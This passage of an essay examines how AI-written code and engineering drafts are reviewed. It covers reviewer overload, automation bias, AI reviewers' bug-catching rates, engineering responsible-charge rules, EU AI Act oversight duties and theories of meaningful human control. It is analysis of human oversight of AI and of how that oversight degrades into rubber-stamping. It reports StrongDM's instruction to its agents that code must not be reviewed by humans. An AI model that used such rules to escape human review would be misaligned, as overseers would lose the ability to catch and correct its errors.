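The design also assumes that developers who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output wasn't rising faster than their colleagues' beforehand, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. With the preferred controls, the gain averages 22 percent over all the months after adoption. Two stricter methods, which never use existing adopters as the comparison group, give 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure is significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues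 argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They may be right, but the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Reviewers had to handle the company's total output, which grew more than output per developer. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in January to April 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

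Falling percentages of a growing total can be misleading, so it helps to convert them into counts. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end.

| Human review | Out of 100 at the start | Out of 310 at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Without a written comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People therefore wrote comments on more pull requests than before, even though the share fell by almost half. However, the growth figures are exact only if the percentages and the total are measured from the same months. The total is measured from January to April 2025, but He and colleagues don't give the starting months for the 89 and 39 percent. The share of merged pull requests with a written comment had peaked at about 48 percent before the target was set. Measured from that peak, commented reviews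 would have grown only 1.4 times.

The first row also fits what individual reviewers did. If commented reviews grew 1.7 times and reviewers 1.5 times, each reviewer commented on only slightly more pull requests on average. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their silent approvals (those with no written comment) roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that people read twice as many changes just as carefully and found nothing more to say, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading and a comment may only point out a typo.

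Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, were the company's main sign of trouble, and they did not rise as a share of pull requests. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. The number of reverts can also grow without raising their share. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer 1.4 times and all pull requests per developer 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, and the records don't show whether they repaired old code or new. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would not reveal faults nobody has found yet or code that is gradually becoming harder to change.

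### What reviewers say has changed

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and collected 2,590 survey responses. Only 322 people answered the questions about how their reviewing had changed. Of these, 71 percent said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15 percent said they do not.

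These reviewers are looking for errors in how the problem was framed, and many are doing so late. In the same group, 44 percent said authors discuss designs with them in advance less than they used to, and 20 percent disagreed. Interviewees said AI makes it easy to build a design and see how it looks. Building first is sensible if people often discover the problem by trying to solve it. But the reviewer may then be the first person other than the author to ask whether the change is needed, when the code is already finished.

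Some reviewers now focus on higher-level questions because AI tools catch many small faults. Others do so because they don't have time for anything else. Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers had done a less thorough review than they wanted. Forty-seven percent said this happened more often than before AI, and 19 percent said less often. Forty-nine percent also said that authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common, while 26 percent said they had become rarer.

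AI review didn't clearly relieve this pressure. Most users said it had improved the quality (78 percent) and speed (68 percent) of their reviews, but none of the survey's four measures of AI review was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools are useless. Still, the findings are a reason not to count on AI review to clear a backlog, especially since METR's developers badly misjudged whether AI had made them faster. Only 9 percent of the people Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable responses, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply.

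### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it can occur even when people have time to check. It can lead to an error of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, or an error of commission, when a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant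 than when it varied. A reviewer who has approved 19 good drafts in a row may similarly miss an error in the twentieth.

Making people answer for a result may not make them check it more carefully. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots flew in a simulator, and making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so asking reviewers what they checked may not reveal what they missed.

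In a later experiment, the same group found that accountability did reduce automation bias when participants had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The effect may therefore depend on what people are accountable for. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, and a reviewer who approves quickly helps colleagues reach that kind of target.

Adding a second person may not help either. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were just as likely to follow the automation's wrong advice and to miss problems it failed to report. These experiments are more than 20 years old, and watching instruments is quite different from reading code, so they are better evidence of how review can fail than of how often it does.

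In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents for open-source projects. They divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first tenth and 42.4 percent in the last, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same months in 2025, approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

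Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. The AI agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have approved more changes because the changes got better. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve than about those they send back.

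Researchers can avoid this problem by giving reviewers code with known flaws. In a 2013 test, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. In another test, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues planted two bugs in different files and gave the files to 106 people to review. The odds of finding one bug were 64 percent lower when its file came last instead of first. For the other bug, the file's position made no difference.

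AI help can also change where reviewers look. In a controlled experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, expert developers who started from an AI's review focused on the code it had pointed to. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time, according to the summary of the results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026).

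Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

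### A procedure for review

Teams can make review easier by changing what reaches the reviewer. Most of the following measures were familiar before AI, and the evidence for them comes largely from surveys and correlations, not trials.

Keeping each change small helps reviewers. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source code changes, each with a bug that people had confirmed. The odds that an AI found the bug fell by about 40 percent for each standard-deviation increase in the size of the change. In earlier studies, human reviewers also made a smaller share of useful comments on larger changes. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so its reviewers had more changes to read, and larger ones. However, splitting changes can hide some faults that appear only when the parts work together. For example, an engineer who reviews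 a bracket and its roller separately may approve both, even though the belt drifts when they are used together.

The author should check the draft before asking anyone else to. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27 percent of respondents chose this as one of the two most helpful measures, a larger share than for any of the 13 alternatives. These are respondents' opinions, and the survey didn't measure how many faults such checks catch. The reviewer in the illustrative team misses between two and three flawed drafts per hundred. If the author removed half the flaws first, she would miss half as many, on the optimistic assumptions that the remaining flaws are no harder to find and that she doesn't relax because somebody has already checked.

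Each draft should come with evidence that the reviewer can check. For the bracket, this would include the frame, the load cases, the calculated stress and sag, and the files needed to rerun the calculation. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Working through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence for 55.2 percent when the change was AI-written, and for 28.5 percent when it was human-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which apparently uses the same survey, reports that reviewers also want a limited scope and a named person who will look after the code once it is merged.

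The growth in silent approvals suggests that people may not apply such standards when they are busy. An explanation of a change is also a poor substitute for test results. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers accepted misleading descriptions of a change. A short list of tests that the reviewer can rerun is probably more useful than a long argument for approval.

Ranking drafts by expected loss lets the reviewer spend her time where a missed flaw would do the most damage. A draft with a 1 percent chance of causing a 1,000-hour loss has an expected loss of 10 hours, so it should come before one with a 10 percent chance of causing a 20-hour loss, which has an expected loss of 2 hours. Meta uses a machine-learning model to predict which code changes will cause an incident in its live services. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives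 the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A random tenth of the changes would include, on average, only 10 percent of the harmful ones. Even with the ranking, 40 percent of the harmful changes would go unflagged. Fregnan's experiment suggests that a bug in the last file of a change may get less attention, so it may help to rank the files within each change too.

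A firm should limit the number of drafts to what its reviewers can handle. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and needs two hours to review a draft properly. If she receives five drafts, a third of them flawed, and catches 92 percent of the flawed ones, she misses about one every seven or eight weeks. If she receives 15, she has 40 minutes for each, and her catch rate might fall to 50 percent. She would then miss two or three flawed drafts every week, about 19 times as many for three times the output. The fall to 50 percent is invented, and a firm would need to measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes.

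If she insists on two hours per draft instead, the queue grows by ten drafts each week. At the company that doubled its output, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge and at least 114 hours at the peak. The company shortened its overall delays mainly by sending fewer changes through that queue.

Meta limits how many AI-written changes from each source it merges each day without human review. These limits are one of many controls, so Meta's results don't show what the limits achieve. A company can also raise the limit by giving people more time to review. Newman and colleagues found that 31 percent of respondents had used or seen this approach, but only 11 percent put it among their two most helpful measures.

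### Replacing human review

The other response to a shortage of reviewers is to let an AI approve the changes. Newman and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Martin Monperrus announces "the end of code review", and the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Other organisations require human review of every change. Approving almost everything after a glance is worse than no review, so the case for dropping human review is strongest where reviewers already do this.

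AI reviewers have also improved quickly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best reviewer found 47.7 percent of the bugs when it used a model from February 2026 and 71.9 percent when it used Claude Opus 5, a model from July, counting only the first five comments in each review. A review with the later model cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. It found 64.2 percent of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. This is the best evidence for it, because those bugs had already got past whatever human review the projects had.

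Yang and colleagues also say that people alone catch 50 percent of the bugs and that people and AI together catch 82.1 percent. Neither figure measures how well people review, because the researchers chose 500 bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 500 that were found afterwards. That fixed the human score at 50 percent. The AI caught 64.2 percent of the bugs found afterwards, which raised the combined score to 82.1 percent. The more useful finding is that the AI missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a team that removed its human reviewers would risk letting those through.

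The benchmark has other limits. It includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't score false alarms. AI reviewers' scores also fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 changes from two large company codebases. In those codebases, only 22.8 percent of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code, the project or how the program behaved when it ran.

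Meta has tried automated approval on a much larger scale. Its system checks who or what wrote each change, excludes sensitive code, applies the risk score, has an AI read the change and then runs further automatic checks. When Adams and colleagues reported on the system, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The revert rate for the changes it reviewed was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth.

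These ratios can't show that the AI is a better reviewer than a person, because Meta gives it only changes it expects to be safe. If a score can put 60 percent of the harmful changes into a flagged tenth, the average change in that tenth would be about 14 times as likely to cause an incident as the average change outside it, even if nobody reviewed either group. To measure the effect of automated review, Meta would have to randomly assign changes with similar risk scores to people or the AI.

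The illustrative cost rule roughly shows when automated review could be worthwhile. Suppose an AI reviewer takes almost no time, catches 72 percent of flawed drafts and never rejects a good one, and the engineer does the rejected tasks by hand. Framing, drafting and redoing the rejected tasks take about 3.1 hours on average, and 9.5 percent of the finished work is flawed. The expected total is 3.1 + 0.095*L* hours, where *L* is the loss from a flaw in hours. This is lower than the total for unreviewed drafts when *L* is above 8 hours, and lower than the total for human review when *L* is below about 39.

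False alarms narrow that range considerably. If the AI also rejects a fifth of the good drafts, automated review is best only when *L* is between about 13 and 22 hours. The 72 percent figure comes from software, so a firm that makes brackets would need its own. It should also check whether the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI that produced the draft, since two copies of one model may both overlook vibration.

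Better models will probably catch a larger share of the errors where a draft departs from the frame. But an AI reviewer can find an error in the frame itself only if it has the missing fact or asks for it, so the 17.0 mm bar might still pass. Firms that automate the review of drafts could still have a person review the frame, which is usually much shorter. The revised frame for the bracket fits in a six-row table, and a machine operator could read it in a minute and ask about the belt.

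## Who answers for the engineering decision

An AI reviewer can approve a draft and let the work go ahead, but it can't answer for the result. Answering for it means explaining the decision when someone asks and accepting the consequences if it was wrong. An AI has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. The American Society of Civil Engineers takes this view in *Policy Statement 573* (2024), which leaves responsibility for planning, design and public safety with the civil engineer because nobody can hold an AI accountable.

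People can also approve work that they couldn't answer for. A reviewer who approves the conveyor bracket after a quick glance can't explain why 17.0 mm was thick enough if she never learned that it holds a roller. Professional rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature refer to the "mere assumption" of responsibility for work "without having control of the work". Signing a drawing makes it easy to find the person to blame, but it doesn't give her that control.

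### Responsible charge

US states license professional engineers, who seal plans for projects such as bridges and water systems. An engineer may seal work only if she was in responsible charge of it. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. The definition comes from a model law by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose members are the state licensing boards. NSPE notes elsewhere that the states' own definitions vary. Many states also exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so the engineer with the bracket may never need a seal, though her employer can still hold her to the same standard.

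NSPE expects an engineer in responsible charge to take part in the work from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who do. Someone who only reviews the documents after others have prepared them is not in responsible charge, however carefully she reads them. NSPE considers it unethical to seal work one didn't control, a practice known as "plan-stamping".

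*BER Case 20-02* recounts how NSPE's Board of Ethical Review softened an earlier opinion that had set an impossible standard for working engineers. The board decided that engineers could seal plans they had not personally prepared, as long as they checked them. NSPE's position statement, revised in 2019, also requires them to be involved in the design.

A Utah provision reproduced by Counsel Stack lets an engineer seal a plan that another licensed engineer or architect partly prepared, if she identifies the portion she is responsible for and reviews it thoroughly. An AI has no licence, so its drafts don't qualify under that provision.

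In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors sets out what responsible charge means when an AI does some of the work. Before sealing it, the engineer should be able to show that she

1. already had the education and experience to do this kind of work,
2. verified the data she gave the AI and controlled any changes to it,
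3. supervised the work in progress as well as the final product, with authority to change or reject either,
4. understands the result well enough to answer questions about it and to reproduce it without the AI, and
5. kept the calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs.

The guidelines require an engineer to reproduce the result, but they don't say whether she must reach the same design herself or only confirm with ordinary engineering software that it performs as claimed. She could do either for the conveyor bracket, since one formula gives its thickness. She could not have arrived by hand at the stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned, though she could confirm its performance with software. The second reading seems more sensible, because the first would exclude drafts that nobody would have thought of, and those may be the most valuable.

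Texas requires less of its engineers. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like any other software tool. The engineer should review its output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, and is responsible for whatever she seals. The board thought its existing rules were adequate and did not add a requirement to reproduce the output.

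Under the NSPE definition, an engineer who only reviews an AI's draft is not in responsible charge of the work. She has a much better claim to it if she also framed the problem, chose the assumptions and directed the revisions.

### An engineer who sealed an AI's plans

NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five new cases announced that September in NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025). Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site. The mentor who used to check A's drafts had just retired. A used one open-source AI tool to draft the report and another, new to the market and unfamiliar to A, to draft the plans.

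Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. A then sealed the work and did not tell the client about the AI. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but found it otherwise satisfactory. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

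| Question | The board's conclusion | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check? | Partly | A was competent and verified the text, but gave the AI private client information without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the plans, given the high-level review? | The tool was acceptable, but A's use of it was not | A sealed the plans without keeping responsible charge |
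| Did A have to disclose the AI? | No, unless the contract required it | The board compared AI to other design software, but advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role |

The board compared the AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should give it guidelines and constraints, challenge its recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it. This is close to the cycle of framing, drafting and reviewing. But the comparison is limited because a firm can ask an intern next year why she chose a dimension, while the AI session may no longer be available.

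The board also distinguished A, who was competent but didn't apply that competence to the plans, from an engineer in an earlier case. That engineer had bought a CD-ROM advertised as able to design any construction project at the click of a mouse, and began offering design and construction services he had no experience in. The board called this unethical because he wasn't competent to do the work.

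The opinion is less clear about how much involvement an engineer needs. A supplied the information for both documents, and the board accepted the report as A's own work largely because A had checked it carefully. The depth of the review therefore seems to have counted for more than the strict definition of responsible charge suggests.

Two other parts of the reasoning are weak. The board treated entering the client's data into open-source software as equivalent to making it public. Anyone can inspect or reuse open-source code, but a firm can run the program on its own computers without sharing any data. Whether A broke a confidence depends on where the software ran. The board also said in its discussion that the duty to give credit warranted disclosing the AI's contribution, but it concluded that there was no duty to disclose. NSPE is a membership society that doesn't issue licences, so a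 licensing board could decide either point differently.

### What other professional bodies expect

NCEES adopted its own position on AI in 2025. It wants engineers to check AI output independently and to document the methods, data and assumptions behind it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the position on to the state's licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not made it a law or rule.

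PEGNL, the engineering regulator for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, has published more detailed requirements. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) makes engineers fully responsible for work that involves AI and doesn't let them blame the software in disciplinary proceedings. They must test a tool on problems with known answers. If they can't inspect how it works, as with most language models, they must compensate with closer review and independent checks. PEGNL can discipline an engineer for ignoring the guideline, but only the courts can decide whether she is legally liable for the harm.

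PEGNL also requires engineers to tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences their work. Under that rule, Engineer A would almost certainly have had to disclose that AI drafted the plans. The stricter rule seems better for the client, who can then decide how carefully to check the work. But it may discourage engineers from using a helpful tool if clients assume that AI makes work worse.

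The regulators agree more about responsibility than about what an engineer has to do to exercise it. So do firms, according to HPAC's *ACEC Research*, a trade-press report on research for the American Council of Engineering Companies. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should ask not only whether an engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool, whether she used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether she accepts full responsibility. The last question probably matters least, because after a failure it is easier for an engineer to accept responsibility than to produce evidence that she controlled the work.

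### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Professional rules govern the engineer, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mainly governs the company that supplies the AI. If a system is high-risk, the supplier must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
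- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift, or it may be such a product itself. Or it may have a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment, border control or the safe operation of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies. The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they perform only minor or preparatory tasks.

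The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. An amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law took effect on 27 July, so suppliers don't yet have to comply with Article 14.

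Even then, much engineering design will probably remain outside it. Suppose one AI designs a bracket for a lift and another decides when the lift's doors may close. The door controller could be high-risk because it performs a safety function in the finished lift. The design tool isn't part of the lift, and the bracket contains no AI, although people could die if it broke. The Act may also cover software that helps to run a power grid but not software that drafted the plans for a substation. The lift must still meet EU safety law however its maker designed it, but Article 14 doesn't guarantee time, information or authority to the engineer who reviews the bracket.

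### Rules for software

Programmers rarely need a licence, so the organisations they work for or contribute to usually decide who must examine an AI's code. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both require human review of every pull request because of security concerns and the need for a person to be responsible. StrongDM forbids such review in its instruction to its agents.

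Written policies on AI are still uncommon among well-known open-source projects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 78 percent permitted contributions made with AI, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required disclosure.

A rule like Debian's ensures that a person approves each change, but someone who barely read the change might comply by silently approving it. StrongDM's rule at least prevents the company from blaming a reviewer for missing a faulty line, but someone still decides what the software should do, which tests it must pass and when to release it. If a company bans code review without naming the people who answer for those decisions, a customer harmed by a fault may find that nobody can explain it.

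### The moral crumple zone

When a company names someone as responsible for a system but gives her little control over it, she can end up taking the blame for its failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

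One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received power to open, so when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

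The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also found faults in their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on to these operators. Calling the accident human error focuses on the operators and leaves out the people who designed the misleading light.

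The operators did decide to cut the cooling, so they had some control, even if it was limited. An investigation should work out what each person could have known and done, and divide the responsibility accordingly. A licensed engineer also has a power those operators lacked, because she can refuse to seal the work and has no emergency to manage while she decides. But if her firm gives her 15 drafts a week and time to review only five, it can use her seal the way Elish describes.

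Regulators can reduce this risk by giving duties to others as well. PEGNL requires firms to approve their AI tools, audit them and train their engineers. NSPE says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. If states adopted that idea, the developer of a faulty design tool might have to answer for it alongside the engineer who used it.

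### When named responsibility improves checking

Supporters of named responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. The idea is plausible, although the experiments with pilots and other volunteers gave mixed results. The illustrative cost rule shows how it could work. Under that rule, an extra hour of review was worthwhile for the firm whenever a flaw would cause a loss of more than 100 hours. An engineer who bore a tenth of the loss and considered only her own share would spend the extra hour only if the total loss would exceed 1,000 hours. If she bore the whole loss, she would make the same choice as the firm. Most engineers care about other people's losses too, so this exaggerates the difference.

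The calculation also assumes that she has an hour to spend. An overloaded reviewer doesn't have that hour, no matter what happens to her if a draft fails. The firm has to send her fewer drafts or hire more reviewers before holding her responsible can have much effect.

She also needs information. Without the problem frame, the source of each load and a way to rerun the tests, she may worry more about the bracket but judge it no better. The control panel at Three Mile Island misled the operators even though their own safety depended on getting the right answer.

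Finally, she needs the authority to refuse. The North Carolina guidelines include this in responsible charge. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material from the state's transport department, an engineer must warn the employer, client or other affected parties, as well as regulators, if somebody overrules her judgement and endangers the public. This duty gives her a strong argument against a manager who wants the drawing today. That may not help much if she expects to lose her job, so the firm also has to make refusal safe.

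Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, sees medicine as a good example of professionals checking AI advice. In *Mishandling AI Tools Puts Engineers at Risk for Ethics Violations* (2025), she notes that nobody has reported harm to patients from Watson for Oncology, a flawed AI system for recommending cancer treatments, and concludes that doctors weighed its advice against their own judgement. They may have, and they could usually ignore advice that didn't suit a patient, but a lack of reported harm doesn't show how carefully they checked.

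If an engineer lacks time, information or authority, her name on the drawing mostly determines who gets blamed. She deserves part of the blame if she knew what was missing and sealed the drawing anyway. The managers who set her workload or withheld the information should answer for those choices too.

### What a decision record should contain

A record made at the time helps the engineer explain her decision later and helps an investigator see whether she had control. She should write it before she releases the work, because people can misremember what they checked. In a column for Instrumentation.co.za, the chemical engineer Gavin Halse suggests asking the AI to list every assumption in its answer and its three biggest weaknesses. She can add the replies to the record if she checks them too.

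Drawing on the North Carolina and PEGNL requirements, a short record could contain

- the decision, its date, and the name of the person who answers for it,
- the final frame, with the source of each load, limit and other input,
- the AI tool and version, what the AI did, and the inputs and outputs,
- the checks, who made them, how, and what they found,
- the changes the engineer made, and any drafts she rejected, with her reasons,
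- the remaining assumptions and doubts, and what would make her reopen the decision, and
- what she told the client about the AI, and any permission to share the client's data.

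## Testing whether people are in control

An investigator can learn from a decision record who approved a bracket and what she checked, but not whether her approval made any difference. If the draft was good, she was right to leave it alone, so the test is whether she would have changed or rejected a bad one. If she would have approved that too, she is part of the process but has no effect on which brackets the company gets.

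The same problem came up in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it. They argue that a person's presence is not enough and quote an example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". A person may also control one part of a system while another part causes the damage, lack the information to respond sensibly, or misjudge what the system can do.

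### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

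They take the idea of tracking partly from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it had been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Correct answers alone don't establish tracking, so someone has to ask what would happen if the facts were different.

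An engineer can test this on the conveyor bracket by supposing that the belt could tolerate a drop of only 0.1 mm instead of 0.2 mm. Under the revised frame, the bar would have to thicken from 26.8 to 33.8 mm. Under the original frame, it would stay at 17.0 mm because that frame leaves the belt out. But tracking applies to the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures, so the approval could still meet the condition if the reviewer knew about the belt and would have rejected the thin bar.

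Tracing often leads back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. With complex technology, the understanding and the sense of responsibility may belong to different people. In the military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Similarly, the developer of a design tool may know that it ignores vibration and expect engineers to check for it. The engineer may know that she is responsible for the bracket but think the tool has accounted for vibration, so neither of them meets the condition.

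Both conditions can hold even when the result is bad. A manager who knows about the belt and still orders the thin bar to save metal controls the decision and deserves the blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they don't claim that control makes a system good.

A more serious problem for an engineering firm is that tracing requires only one person in the chain to understand the system. The engineer who approves the drawing does not have to understand it at all, as long as a colleague who wrote the frame does and accepts responsibility. That may be a safe way to make brackets, but then the firm should name the colleague as the person who answers for the design.

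The conditions also leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. Later work has tried to make the conditions easier to apply. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to remove an ambiguity in the account. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio) works towards design requirements for tracking, using the example of cars that can switch between human and automated driving.

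### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person doing the overseeing. They assume that her main job is to reduce risk, and argue that she is effective if and only if she has

- causal power, meaning that something she can do would make a relevant difference,
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise the risk and choose the right action,
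- self-control, meaning that she is able to make a decision and carry it out, and
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

The engineer who approved the 17.0 mm bar had causal power if the workshop would have stopped when she told it to. She lacked epistemic access if nobody had told her about the belt. She may have had enough self-control to check one drawing on a quiet morning, but not the last of 15 in a busy week. If her bonus depended on the number of drawings released, she may not have had fitting intentions.

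Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. An unattractive option can still be a real one. An engineer who can stop a delivery by angering an important customer has causal power, although she may be reluctant to use it.

They argue that the first three conditions are together what makes a person morally responsible. If they are right, a firm can't make an engineer morally responsible for a bracket just by putting her name on it.

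The definition's main weakness is that it is nearly circular. An overseer has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, which doesn't help a firm decide how much to tell her. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. They also list 16 factors that may help or hinder an overseer, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure, but say that working out the effects of some will take considerable research. The same factor can both help and hinder. An engineer who must explain her decisions may pay more attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the AI, she may stop overriding it.

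*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the design of the job. It recommends stimulating work, autonomy and a role in which people feel their contribution matters. A firm that has its best engineer do nothing but approve drafts may therefore weaken the attention it relies on.

### How an approval rule can protect a bad tool

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some protect the discretion of the official who decides, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

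Green first claims that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that estimates a defendant's risk, but they typically made worse decisions when they did, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem, because in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

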